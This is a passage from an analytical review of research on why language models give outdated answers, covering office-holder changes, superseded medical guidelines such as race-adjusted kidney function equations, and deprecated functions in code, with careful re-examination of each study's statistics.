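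In a second experiment, Li and colleagues examined where such preferences come from by attributing conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one group more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people too, even though each version of those claims appeared in only one biography. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

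New guidelines might benefit from the first effect, because official bodies write formally. But textbooks and journal articles also contain decades of old advice in formal prose. The second effect could work against the new advice, because a website that often adopts changes before everyone else will disagree with most of the corpus, just as an unreliable website does.

These experiments fine-tuned models on a few short texts per person, and most of the preferences were modest. They show that equal numbers of pages need not have equal influence, but they do not show how much influence a real guideline would have compared with a thousand blog posts.

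### When the newer fact is stored but loses

A model may have learned a newer fact and still give the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four small base models from three families for this, using 8,746 changes of office-holder from 2010 to 2024. They took the changes from the public database Wikidata, and the posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach.

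For each change, they asked the models who holds the post and compared the probabilities of the older and newer names. They averaged the log probabilities over the tokens in each name so that long names would not be at a disadvantage. The older name was more probable in 53 to 54 percent of the records, with little difference between the models.

This is only slightly more than half, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues found answers that used to be correct in 81 percent of their cases. The two tests differ a lot because the 18 facts in the earlier study have many past answers that a model could give, while Hossain and colleagues compared just two names. Many of the posts in Hossain and colleagues' test are also obscure, and a model that had learned neither name would choose the older one about half the time.

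To separate conflict from ignorance of the newer name, the researchers repeated each question about the holder with a date, beginning "As of 2024, who was". They kept a record only if the newer name had an average probability of at least e^(−3), or about 5 percent, per token when the date was included. The smallest model met this condition for 28 percent of the records, and Llama 3.1 for 66 percent. They counted a conflict if the older name was more probable without the date and the newer name was more probable with it.

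They then also tried to get the newer name by putting a short date, such as "In 2024:", before the original question and, separately, by telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Conflicts | Share of kept records | Corrected by a short date | Corrected by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
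| Mistral 7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The date was much more effective than the instruction. But part of the date's success comes from the test's design, because a record counted as a conflict only if a similar dated question had already worked.

The conflicts also make up only 2 to 13 percent of the outdated preferences, or 101 to 596 of the roughly 4,700 records in which each model favoured the older name. In the rest, either the newer name did not meet the 5 percent condition or the older name stayed ahead even with the date. So for most of these records, the test gives no evidence that the model had a newer answer available.

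Where there was a conflict, the newer name was clearly available inside the model. When Hossain and colleagues copied the model's internal state at one layer from the dated question into the undated one, the answer changed in 72 to 85 percent of cases. But the test only compares two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text instead of a name, and neither adding a date nor any other method consistently produced the newer name.

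Hossain and colleagues consider it possible that the older names won because they were more common in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families rather than counting names in a corpus. The timing of the conflicts offers some support for this explanation. In the three larger models, conflicts were most frequent for changes in 2020 and 2021. A plausible reason is that text about earlier successors had already accumulated, while the models had seen too little about later ones to learn their names.

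The models mostly had conflicts over different facts. Of the 1,287 records with a conflict in at least one model, only six had a conflict in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 of these records, but the two Qwen models, which have the same training data, shared only 38. Hossain and colleagues suggest that how recent the training data is may matter more than the model's family. The difference between the pairs is less striking as a proportion of each model's conflicts, since the shared records make up 40 percent of Mistral's and 38 percent of the smaller Qwen model's.

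Finished chatbots also give outdated names. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 2 chatbot with a cutoff of September 2022. It named Thomas Tuchel as coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain, although his term had ended before the cutoff.

Hossain and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six chatbots to distinguish outdated answers from names that had never been correct. Given one answer of each type, it ranked them correctly 96 percent of the time on average. This suggests that the outdated answers are not just guesses. Detecting a conflict before the model answers would be more useful, but their detector for this was little better than chance.

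### Dates and new information in the prompt

Including a date in a question may help a model less when the question is about advice than when it is about office-holders. Text about a president often mentions the years of the term, so a model can learn to connect the year with the name. A page about passwords may not mention a year, so someone who asks what experts recommended "as of 2026" might still get the advice that most undated pages give.

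Telling a model the date can also change one part of its behaviour and not another. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models what the current year was, testing 351 values. The models reported that year correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7 percent of the time. A chatbot that gives the right date may therefore not be using knowledge that is current to that date.

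Another approach is to put the new claim in the prompt, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares how 31 models respond when the prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised. Models tended to rely more on memory when they were larger and when the topic was more frequent. The effect varied between model families, and rephrasing the question or adding unrelated text could change it substantially. Training after pretraining made some families rely more on the prompt and others less.

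Frequency may therefore matter even when a chatbot has been given the current guideline. The old advice would be hardest to displace on popular questions, where the corpus contains the most text. However, a test that contradicts a well-known fact differs somewhat from a search that returns a credible new guideline.

### The order of training

The order of a model's training data can make a large difference, as Zhao and Zhu (2026) show in *Specialists Learn Faster*, though under frequency matching it should make none. They invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. Each person's birthday stayed the same, but employers changed. Zhao and Zhu trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records in random order.

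The models that read the records in order learned the most recent facts and quickly forgot earlier ones. The models that read them in random order could answer questions about any year if the question included a date. Suppose a person's records are spread evenly over one job from 2000 to 2019 and another from 2020 to 2024, so that 80 percent of them list the old employer. A model that matched those frequencies would name the old employer 80 percent of the time when a question had no date, whereas a model that had just read the latest records would usually name the new one.

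Zhao and Zhu also combined the two arrangements by shuffling the records up to 2020 and keeping the later ones in order. Of the arrangements they tried, only this one produced a model that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present.

A similar method worked on Gemma 2, a fully trained 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Briefly training it further on recent records, in order, raised its accuracy on undated questions about current facts from 42 to 98 percent. Some of this gain probably came from repeating the facts, regardless of their order.

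Real corpora are harder to put in order. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The models forgot much of the older material unless the training repeated some of it. Without repetition, perplexity on earlier months was about 9 percent higher than for a model trained on all the months together. Taking half of each month's training data from earlier months and gradually lowering the learning rate removed the difference.

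Forgetting did harm in some subjects but not others. Repeating old crawls improved predictions of answers about mathematics, where old material is still useful, but worsened predictions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum where content changes faster. For facts from Wikipedia, models often did best years after training on the crawl from the matching month, even without repetition. One likely reason is that later crawls still contain the older facts.

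For the same reason, training on crawls in order would not eliminate old advice. In the earlier example of thirteen yearly crawls, even a model that remembered only the 2025 crawl would be left with text that gives the old advice 44 percent of the time. Ordering pages by when they were written would help more, where that date is known. Most developers also mix their crawls together, so recent text has no special position during the main part of pretraining.

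A fact that a model appears to have forgotten may still be stored in it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model could answer only 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts if each lesson had repeated the same statement, compared with 46 percent if each lesson had used 24 varied examples.

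The researchers then examined 54 cases from the repeated lessons in which the model failed every question about a fact. The log probability of the statement typically kept 69 percent of its original increase. The later lessons covered other subjects and did not contradict the earlier facts, so this does not directly test whether new advice replaces old. But it suggests that further training can stop a model from giving a claim without removing it from the model.

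Models also keep a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence, using made-up names for the people. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy. After thirty more passes of training on all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

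In principle, a model could use this trace to favour what it learned last. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether it does, since none of their sets contradicted one another. The trace would not help identify the newer claim in a shuffled corpus, because a model might train on a page from 2005 after one from 2025.

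## Do models recommend superseded medical practices?

Models do recommend superseded medical practices, although they usually choose the current recommendation when a multiple-choice question offers both. In one large test, GPT-5 chose the current option in 70.7 percent of cases and the outdated one in 15.1 percent. Outdated answers seem to be much more common to questions about kidney function and lung cancer. The main medical tests measure how often models give old advice, but they offer only limited evidence about why, because none includes a count of the old and new claims in a model's training text.

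### Race and kidney function

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it with an equation that uses age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

For years the standard equations also raised the estimate by a fixed percentage if the patient was Black. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* gives the increase as 21.2 percent for the MDRD equation and 15.9 percent for the later CKD-EPI equation.

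A higher estimate suggests healthier kidneys. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the white patient's estimate is 55. The 2009 version of CKD-EPI would give the Black patient 55 × 1.159, or about 64. An estimate that stays below 60 is one of the usual criteria for chronic kidney disease, so only the white patient would meet it.

In 2021 researchers published a version of the kidney function equation without race, and the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended leaving race out. According to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, dropping race from the calculation reclassified one in three Black patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. The old adjustment has lost its official support, though Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health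 Algorithms* describes continuing debate about how kidney algorithms should account for race.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. When asked only how to calculate estimated GFR, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended including race, two years after that practice was superseded. Some answers justified this with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass.

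Chatbots could give race-based answers about kidneys even when the question did not mention race. For lung capacity, where doctors had used a similar race adjustment, they gave such answers only when the question mentioned race. All four chatbots correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected answers on subjects with well-known misinformation, which would leave errors involving obscure equations uncorrected.

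The two OpenAI models may have given the old equation because their training text contained little about the new one. Most of that text dates from before the autumn of 2021, when the new equation was published.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the adjustment in GPT-4 and two newer models. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked each model to estimate every patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as CKD-EPI to the answers. Because CKD-EPI multiplies its terms together, its logarithm is a sum:

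log(estimate) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + log *ε* (if the patient is Black).

The fitted value of *ε* is the factor by which the model raises its estimate for a Black patient.

| Equation or model | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| MDRD | 1.212 |
| CKD-EPI, 2009 | 1.159 |
| CKD-EPI, 2021 | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as that of the dropped 2009 equation. If a model applied the 2009 multiplier to a fraction *q* of the patients and no multiplier to the rest, the fitted value would be 1.159^*q*, which makes *q* about 0.96 for GPT-4 and about 0.05 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier is higher than that of either old equation, so no such mixture can explain it.

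GPT-4's result of 0.96 is close to the old share of 94 percent calculated for web text two years after a change, while Gemini's is only 0.05. Large developers draw on much of the same public text, so the gap is probably due in large part to how they selected that text or trained the models afterwards, but they disclose too little to tell which.

The models were not simply applying a memorised equation, however. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, whereas for the same patients the 2009 equation averages 97.4 and the 2021 equation 92.7. Every prompt stated the patient's race, which may have encouraged the models to use it. All three models are several generations old, so the multipliers are weak evidence about current chatbots.

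### Verdicts that changed

Kidney function is a single case that researchers chose because they suspected a problem. *Facts Fade Fast* tested eight models more broadly, on the 512 questions where Cochrane's reviewers had changed their verdict. The models judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict in 32.0 to 40.6 percent of their answers, and the paper concludes that all of them had memorised outdated medical information.

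But a model that picked one of the three labels at random would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. With 512 questions, chance alone would usually produce a rate between 29.2 and 37.4 percent. Five of the eight models fall within that range. The other three, GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek-V3, are slightly above it.

Even those three may just have tended to answer "not enough information," which was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the new one for only 160. A model that always gave this answer would match the old verdict 46 percent of the time and the new one 31 percent. A model that always answered "supported" would match the old verdict 30 percent of the time and the new one 43 percent.

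The paper's main comparison uses a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "supported", precision is the share of the model's "supported" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly supported claims that the model labels as such. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A precision of 50 percent and a recall of 25 percent, for instance, give an F1 of 33 percent. The researchers averaged F1 over the three labels, once with the old verdicts as the correct answers and once with the new ones. Models that rely on outdated knowledge should score higher against the old verdicts.

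| Model | Outdated verdicts given | F1, old verdicts | F1, new verdicts | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 |
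| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which do not match its own scores.)

Six models scored higher against the old verdicts and two against the new ones, though the largest difference was in favour of the new verdicts. Random guessing would score about 33 against either set, and none of the models did much better than that.

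The old verdicts are also a poor proxy for superseded practices. Only 152 of them, or 30 percent, were "supported", the label closest to an endorsement. When reviewers change a verdict from "not enough information" to a firm answer, a model that gives the old verdict is missing a new finding rather than recommending something that experts have dropped.

The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. The researchers read many of the wrong answers and found that the most common cause of error was reliance on outdated references. The models often mentioned reviews that were at least ten years old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the average F1 for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. Training cutoffs might explain the low scores in 2023 and 2024, but not those from 2017 to 2022.

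### Old and new guidelines side by side

Guidelines are closer to the advice a patient would receive. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced successive versions of guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic. They used a language model to find changed recommendations and write a multiple-choice question about each one. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions, each with one option that matches the current guideline, one that matches an earlier version, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

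One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. The Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline set the threshold for obesity at an index of 25, so she would not have been considered obese. Its 2024 guideline also considers waist size and related illness, under which she has clinical obesity.

| Model | Current option | Outdated option | Either wrong answer | "I don't know" |
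|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining answers were invalid, which was the case for about 9 percent of those from the OpenAI models.

The models chose the outdated option far more often than the other wrong ones. GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often as the average wrong answer, and Llama 3.1 8B between three and four times as often. Some of this preference could come from how the questions were made. The outdated option comes from a real guideline, whereas a language model invented the other two, so the outdated one may sound more sensible.

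Even so, the models gave old advice less often than frequency matching would predict. Counting only answers that were either current or outdated, 18 percent of GPT-5's and 32 percent of Llama's were outdated. The formula for the old share gives 44 percent for web text ten years after a change, and more for recent changes or scholarly text. The updated guidelines in the benchmark date from 2008 to 2026, so many of the changes are recent.

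However, the instructions for writing the questions required each one to name the guideline's source and year, as in "According to the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity guideline issued in 2024". The benchmark therefore tests cued recall, which is how well a model retrieves something after a specific reminder. As with the questions about office-holders, a date can prompt a newer answer, but patients rarely ask what a particular society recommended in a particular year.

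The answer options may also contain hints. In a published example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the option that matches the current guideline is the longest and most detailed of the four. A model could select it for those features alone, without any information about the guideline.

Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. The decline fits the prediction that models give more outdated advice about recent changes.

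Accuracy could decline gradually even if each model always gives its most likely answer. The model would switch to the new advice at a different time for each recommendation, depending on how quickly writers had adopted it. These sudden switches would look like a gradual decline when averaged over hundreds of questions. But accuracy can also fall because a model knows little about a new guideline, and the results by year do not separate outdated answers from other errors.

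### Asking for the old version

If old text dominates a corpus, a model should know the old version of a recommendation at least as well as the new one. Guan and colleagues tested this by changing the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option correct. Models were 25 to 54 percent as accurate on these questions as on the originals. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget historical knowledge.

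A simpler explanation is that the year had little effect on the models' answers. If it had no effect, a model would choose the same options in both tests, so its accuracy on the historical questions would equal its rate of choosing the outdated option in the original test. Dividing that rate by the original accuracy gives 17 percent for GPT-4o, 21 percent for GPT-5, 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 51 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, the highest of the fourteen models. Most of the apparent forgetting could therefore be a tendency to choose the current option regardless of the question.

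GPT-5 did make some use of the year. In a later comparison, Guan and colleagues report that it was 79.7 percent accurate on current guidelines and 37.7 percent accurate on historical ones. They do not explain why the first figure is higher than the 70.7 percent in the main results, but excluding invalid and "I don't know" answers gives almost exactly 79.7 percent. With those answers excluded, GPT-5 chose the outdated option about 17 percent of the time when the question named the current guideline and about 38 percent when it named the older one. GPT-4.1's rate rose less, from about 19 to 27 percent.

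Either way, the result counts against the prediction that models recall old versions at least as well as new ones. The share of old text could still have an effect, because nobody checked whether old text outnumbers new text on these 721 questions. Later training could also have taught the models to avoid the old recommendation even when a user asks for it.

In another test, Guan and colleagues asked five models whether they agreed with a recommendation according to the latest guideline in a given year. They repeated the question for every year from 2000 to 2026, using both the old recommendation and the new one. Ideally, a model would accept the old recommendation until the guideline changed and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6 percent of cases and switched in the wrong year in another 5.5 percent. In 78 percent, its answers followed no consistent pattern.

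For 22 percent of the pairs of recommendations, GPT-4.1 accepted the new one and rejected the old one for every year. It did the reverse for 5 percent. All five models favoured the new version more often than the old, though for Qwen 2.5 7B the difference was only 15 percent versus 13 percent. The sample was probably only 55 pairs, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/55.

MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, had a different problem. In 53 percent of cases it agreed with both recommendations in every year.

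### Agreeing with advice that never existed

A model that agrees with whatever it reads will endorse old advice regardless of its training text. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) incidentally provide a check on this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 current recommendations, mainly on HIV and diabetes, and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. For example, they might change an age limit from 60 to 70 or replace one drug with another. They placed both versions in short clinical scenarios and asked seven models whether to follow the advice.

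GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90 percent of scenarios but rejected the altered version in only 39.5 percent. Qwen 2.5 72B endorsed 92 percent of the current advice and rejected 28 percent of the altered advice. The much smaller Ministral 8B rejected the most altered advice, 80 percent.

Wu and colleagues invented the outdated recommendations in their test, so these may never have appeared in a guideline or a training corpus. GPT-4o still accepted 60 percent of them. Wu and colleagues interpret these results as difficulty in rejecting outdated recommendations, but the model may have accepted recommendations it had never seen. Agreement with a real old recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a model learned it from old text. Tests that make the model choose between two versions are more informative.

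### Lung cancer guidelines

The strongest sign of outdated recommendations in recent models comes from a test with some outdated answers. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Experts compared its answers with the latest NCCN guidelines and found that 92.2 percent were still right for liver cancer, but only 43.8 percent for the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year.

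A model that always gave the current answer on lung cancer would therefore score about 44 percent against the old answers. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1 percent. Huang and colleagues note that a high score on the old answers may partly reflect outdated knowledge, and their figures give a rough minimum for how much. The answer has changed for 56.2 percent of the questions. Even if GPT-5.4 got every unchanged question right, the other 38.3 points of its score must come from the changed ones, so it gave the old answer to at least 68 percent of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure is at least 73 percent.

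| Model | Liver cancer, 92% still current | Lung cancer, 44% still current | Changed lung questions answered the old way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 85.1% | at least 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.3% | 82.1% | at least 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 65.8% | at least 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 50.6% | at least 12% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 66.7% | 25.0% | no lower limit |

The two best models did almost as well on lung cancer as on liver cancer, as if the lung cancer guideline had hardly changed. These changes were at most about two years old, and the formula gives an old share of at least 94 percent for changes that recent. Some models may have finished training before many of them appeared.

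The calculation assumes that the options for each changed question included the current answer. If they didn't, a model had to choose an old answer or a wrong one. The questions had also been public since 2025, so a model could have been trained on them and their answers. A low score does not show that a model is up to date, since Kimi 2.5 may have chosen answers that were never right.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions written from the 2026 cancer guidelines. Its score on lung cancer questions, graded against outdated answers, fell from 32.7 percent to between 23 and 29 percent, depending on the format of the training questions. Its score on liver cancer rose from 63.1 percent to as much as 82.1 percent. Both changes would be expected if the model was learning current guidelines, but anyone who judged it only by the lung cancer score would conclude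 that it had become worse.

They also wrote a test with 1,992 cases on cancer staging, which describes how far a tumour has spread. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was right on 54.5 percent of the cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and on 62.6 percent of those where the rules had changed less often. Frequent revision may leave more outdated rules in the training text, but the cancers with frequently revised rules may also be harder to stage.

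### When the model can see the new guideline

A chatbot that looks up the current guideline should depend less on what it learned in training. Guan and colleagues tried this with ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that let a model search medical databases before it answers.

| Model and search system | Current guidelines | Historical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
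| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse gained more than two points on current guidelines, and two of the four combinations did slightly worse than the model alone. Searching helped more with historical guidelines, where the models had more room to improve. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the right guideline along with several other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to conflicts between the documents.

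Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested models without a search step because searches can fail in many ways. They built a benchmark called ChronoEvo, with 1,709 changes to recommendations, from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues collected. Each prompt gave the model the old recommendation, its year and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked it to update the recommendation.

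GPT-5 graded whether each response identified the direction of the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it fully incorporated the change, including every important detail about doses, thresholds and eligible patients.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
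| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the fourteen models. Larger models within a family usually scored higher, but the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. Two physicians who graded 300 responses found an even wider gap, with 92 percent recognising the change and 52 percent fully incorporating it. Of the 144 responses that did not fully incorporate it, they judged 61 clinically incorrect.

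Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate the new evidence in 41.5 percent of its responses, but it wrongly kept superseded guidance in only 5.9 percent. More often it left out a detail or got one wrong, such as the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients it covers. Explicitly instructing the model to put the new evidence first reduced the rate of keeping old guidance to 4.3 percent, but barely changed how often it fully incorporated the new evidence.

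Qwen3-4B kept old content more often after some types of guideline change than others. It did so in 10.7 percent of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6 percent where the recommendation had been extended to more patients, and 3.0 percent where the guideline had added something new. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts and the years between the two guidelines, the odds of keeping old content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty as for additions (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). Additions are a low baseline, though, because they usually leave no earlier recommendation to keep.

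The number of years between the two versions did not predict whether the model kept old content. The model should have kept more old content when the gap was longer if recommendations that stand for longer leave more text behind and more text makes them harder to displace.

This is only weak evidence against an effect of the corpus. The gap measures how long the old version stood, not how much people wrote about it or how long ago it changed. The prompt also contained the old recommendation, so the model could have copied it instead of recalling it from training. Zeng and colleagues also collected answers to prompts with no guideline text, but they don't report the results in the main text. Those answers would be a much better test of what the model had learned.

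## Do models write outdated code as often as the corpus does?

Overall, models use outdated functions about as often as they appear in the corpus, but this match proves little. In the largest test, 32 percent of the public code collected used an outdated function. When models used either an outdated function or its replacement, they chose the outdated one 25 to 37 percent of the time. But the prompts had the same 32 percent share of outdated code, and the models mostly followed the code in the prompt. For several libraries, the two rates do not match.

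A library is a package of functions that other programs can call. When its maintainers want to replace a function, they usually deprecate it first, which means telling users to stop using it and naming a replacement. The old function may keep working for several more releases. The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, have replaced its least-squares function twice, deprecating `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019 and `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

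Software is the best place to test whether models give outdated answers more often when more of the corpus is outdated, because a program can count calls to the old and new functions in both public code and the code a model writes. In medicine, someone has to read each paper to find out whether it supports the old or the new advice.

### Completing 28,125 snippets

For *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) listed deprecated functions and their replacements from the documentation of eight Python libraries. They then searched public repositories for code that used either function and dropped pairs where they found only one of the two, which left 145 of the 247 pairs. The dropped pairs would have been useful here, since in some of them the deprecated function accounted for 0 or 100 percent of uses.

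The search produced 9,022 snippets that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. Wang and colleagues cut each snippet off just before the call and had seven models, ranging from CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, to GPT-3.5, write the next line. Between 77 and 91 percent of the completions used neither function, and the results below exclude them.

| Model | All prompts | Prompts from old code | Prompts from new code |
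|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 24.9% | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| CodeGen 2B | 32.6% | 89.6% | 11.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 34.2% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27.2% | 69.7% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 34.4% | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 34.2% | 86.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.4% | 85.7% | 17.8% |

The models used the deprecated function 70 to 90 percent of the time in old code and 9 to 18 percent in new code. A model that ignored the prompt and matched the corpus would use it about 32 percent of the time in both, so the results don't fit that pattern, although the first column looks like frequency matching.

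The overall rate therefore depends on how many prompts of each type the researchers used. CodeLlama wrote one of the two functions in 21.6 percent of completions for old code and 24.3 percent for new code. If half the prompts had come from old code, its overall rate would have been

(0.216 × 0.869 + 0.243 × 0.121) / (0.216 + 0.243) = 0.47.

With nine old prompts for every new one, it would have been 79 percent. The training corpus would have been the same each time.

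Existing code gives a model many hints. One prompt, for example, begins by checking that the installed version of PyTorch is at least 1.9, the release that deprecated `torch.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities the six open models gave the two names. The deprecated name was more probable on average in old code, and the replacement was more probable in new code. Some models may have been reciting memorized code, since their developers trained them on public repositories much like the ones in the search.

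The corpus may still have an effect. A model has to learn from somewhere which function goes with which context, and one that had learned this perfectly would still average 32 percent on prompts with this mix. The test can't show which function a model prefers when the prompt gives no hint, such as when someone starts a new project.

Later work confirms how much the surrounding code matters. In *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) removed new-code prompts that resembled the old code from the same collection. Four models wrote the deprecated function in 4.9 to 10.8 percent of all completions on the remaining new code, compared with 22.7 to 63.0 percent on a set drawn mostly from old code. The mostly old set is somewhat biased because it also includes some new-code prompts on which the model had already failed.

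*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores code once with deprecated functions allowed and once without. For new code, the best of its adapted models passed 31.7 percent of tasks when deprecated functions were allowed and 26.8 percent when they were not. When the task was to move existing code to another version, the figures were 80.5 and 50.0 percent. So about 15 percent of the working solutions for new code used deprecated functions, compared with 38 percent for converted code. The tasks differ in other ways too, and the test is probably small, since all four pass rates are multiples of 1/82.

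### Eight libraries compared

If the share of outdated code in the corpus determines how often models write it, models should produce more outdated completions for libraries where that share is higher. This comparison can be made from Wang and colleagues' counts, though they do not make it themselves.

| Library | Function pairs | Outdated share of snippets | Deprecated function chosen | Similarity of old and new code |
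|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 4 | 14% | 30–50% | 0.094 |
| NumPy | 3 | 16% | under 20% | 0.056 |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 24% | under 25% | 0.078 |
| seaborn | 3 | 40% | 20–60% | 0.054 |
| PyTorch | 21 | 42% | 50–70% | 0.126 |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 45% | under 20% | 0.060 |
| pandas | 10 | 50% | 30–80% | 0.193 |
| Transformers | 29 | 61% | 40–100% | 0.672 |

The predictions for NumPy and TensorFlow fit well. The ranges for seaborn, pandas and Transformers include the predicted values but are too wide to be strong evidence of a fit, and there were only 138 snippets for pandas and 163 for Transformers. The predictions for SciPy and scikit-learn do not fit. SciPy has the smallest outdated share, but models chose its deprecated functions more than twice as often as that share predicts. They chose scikit-learn's deprecated functions less than half as often as predicted.

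Following the prompt does not explain the results for SciPy and scikit-learn either. If CodeLlama had followed its average tendencies in old and new code, its deprecated rates would be about 23 percent and 46 percent, respectively.

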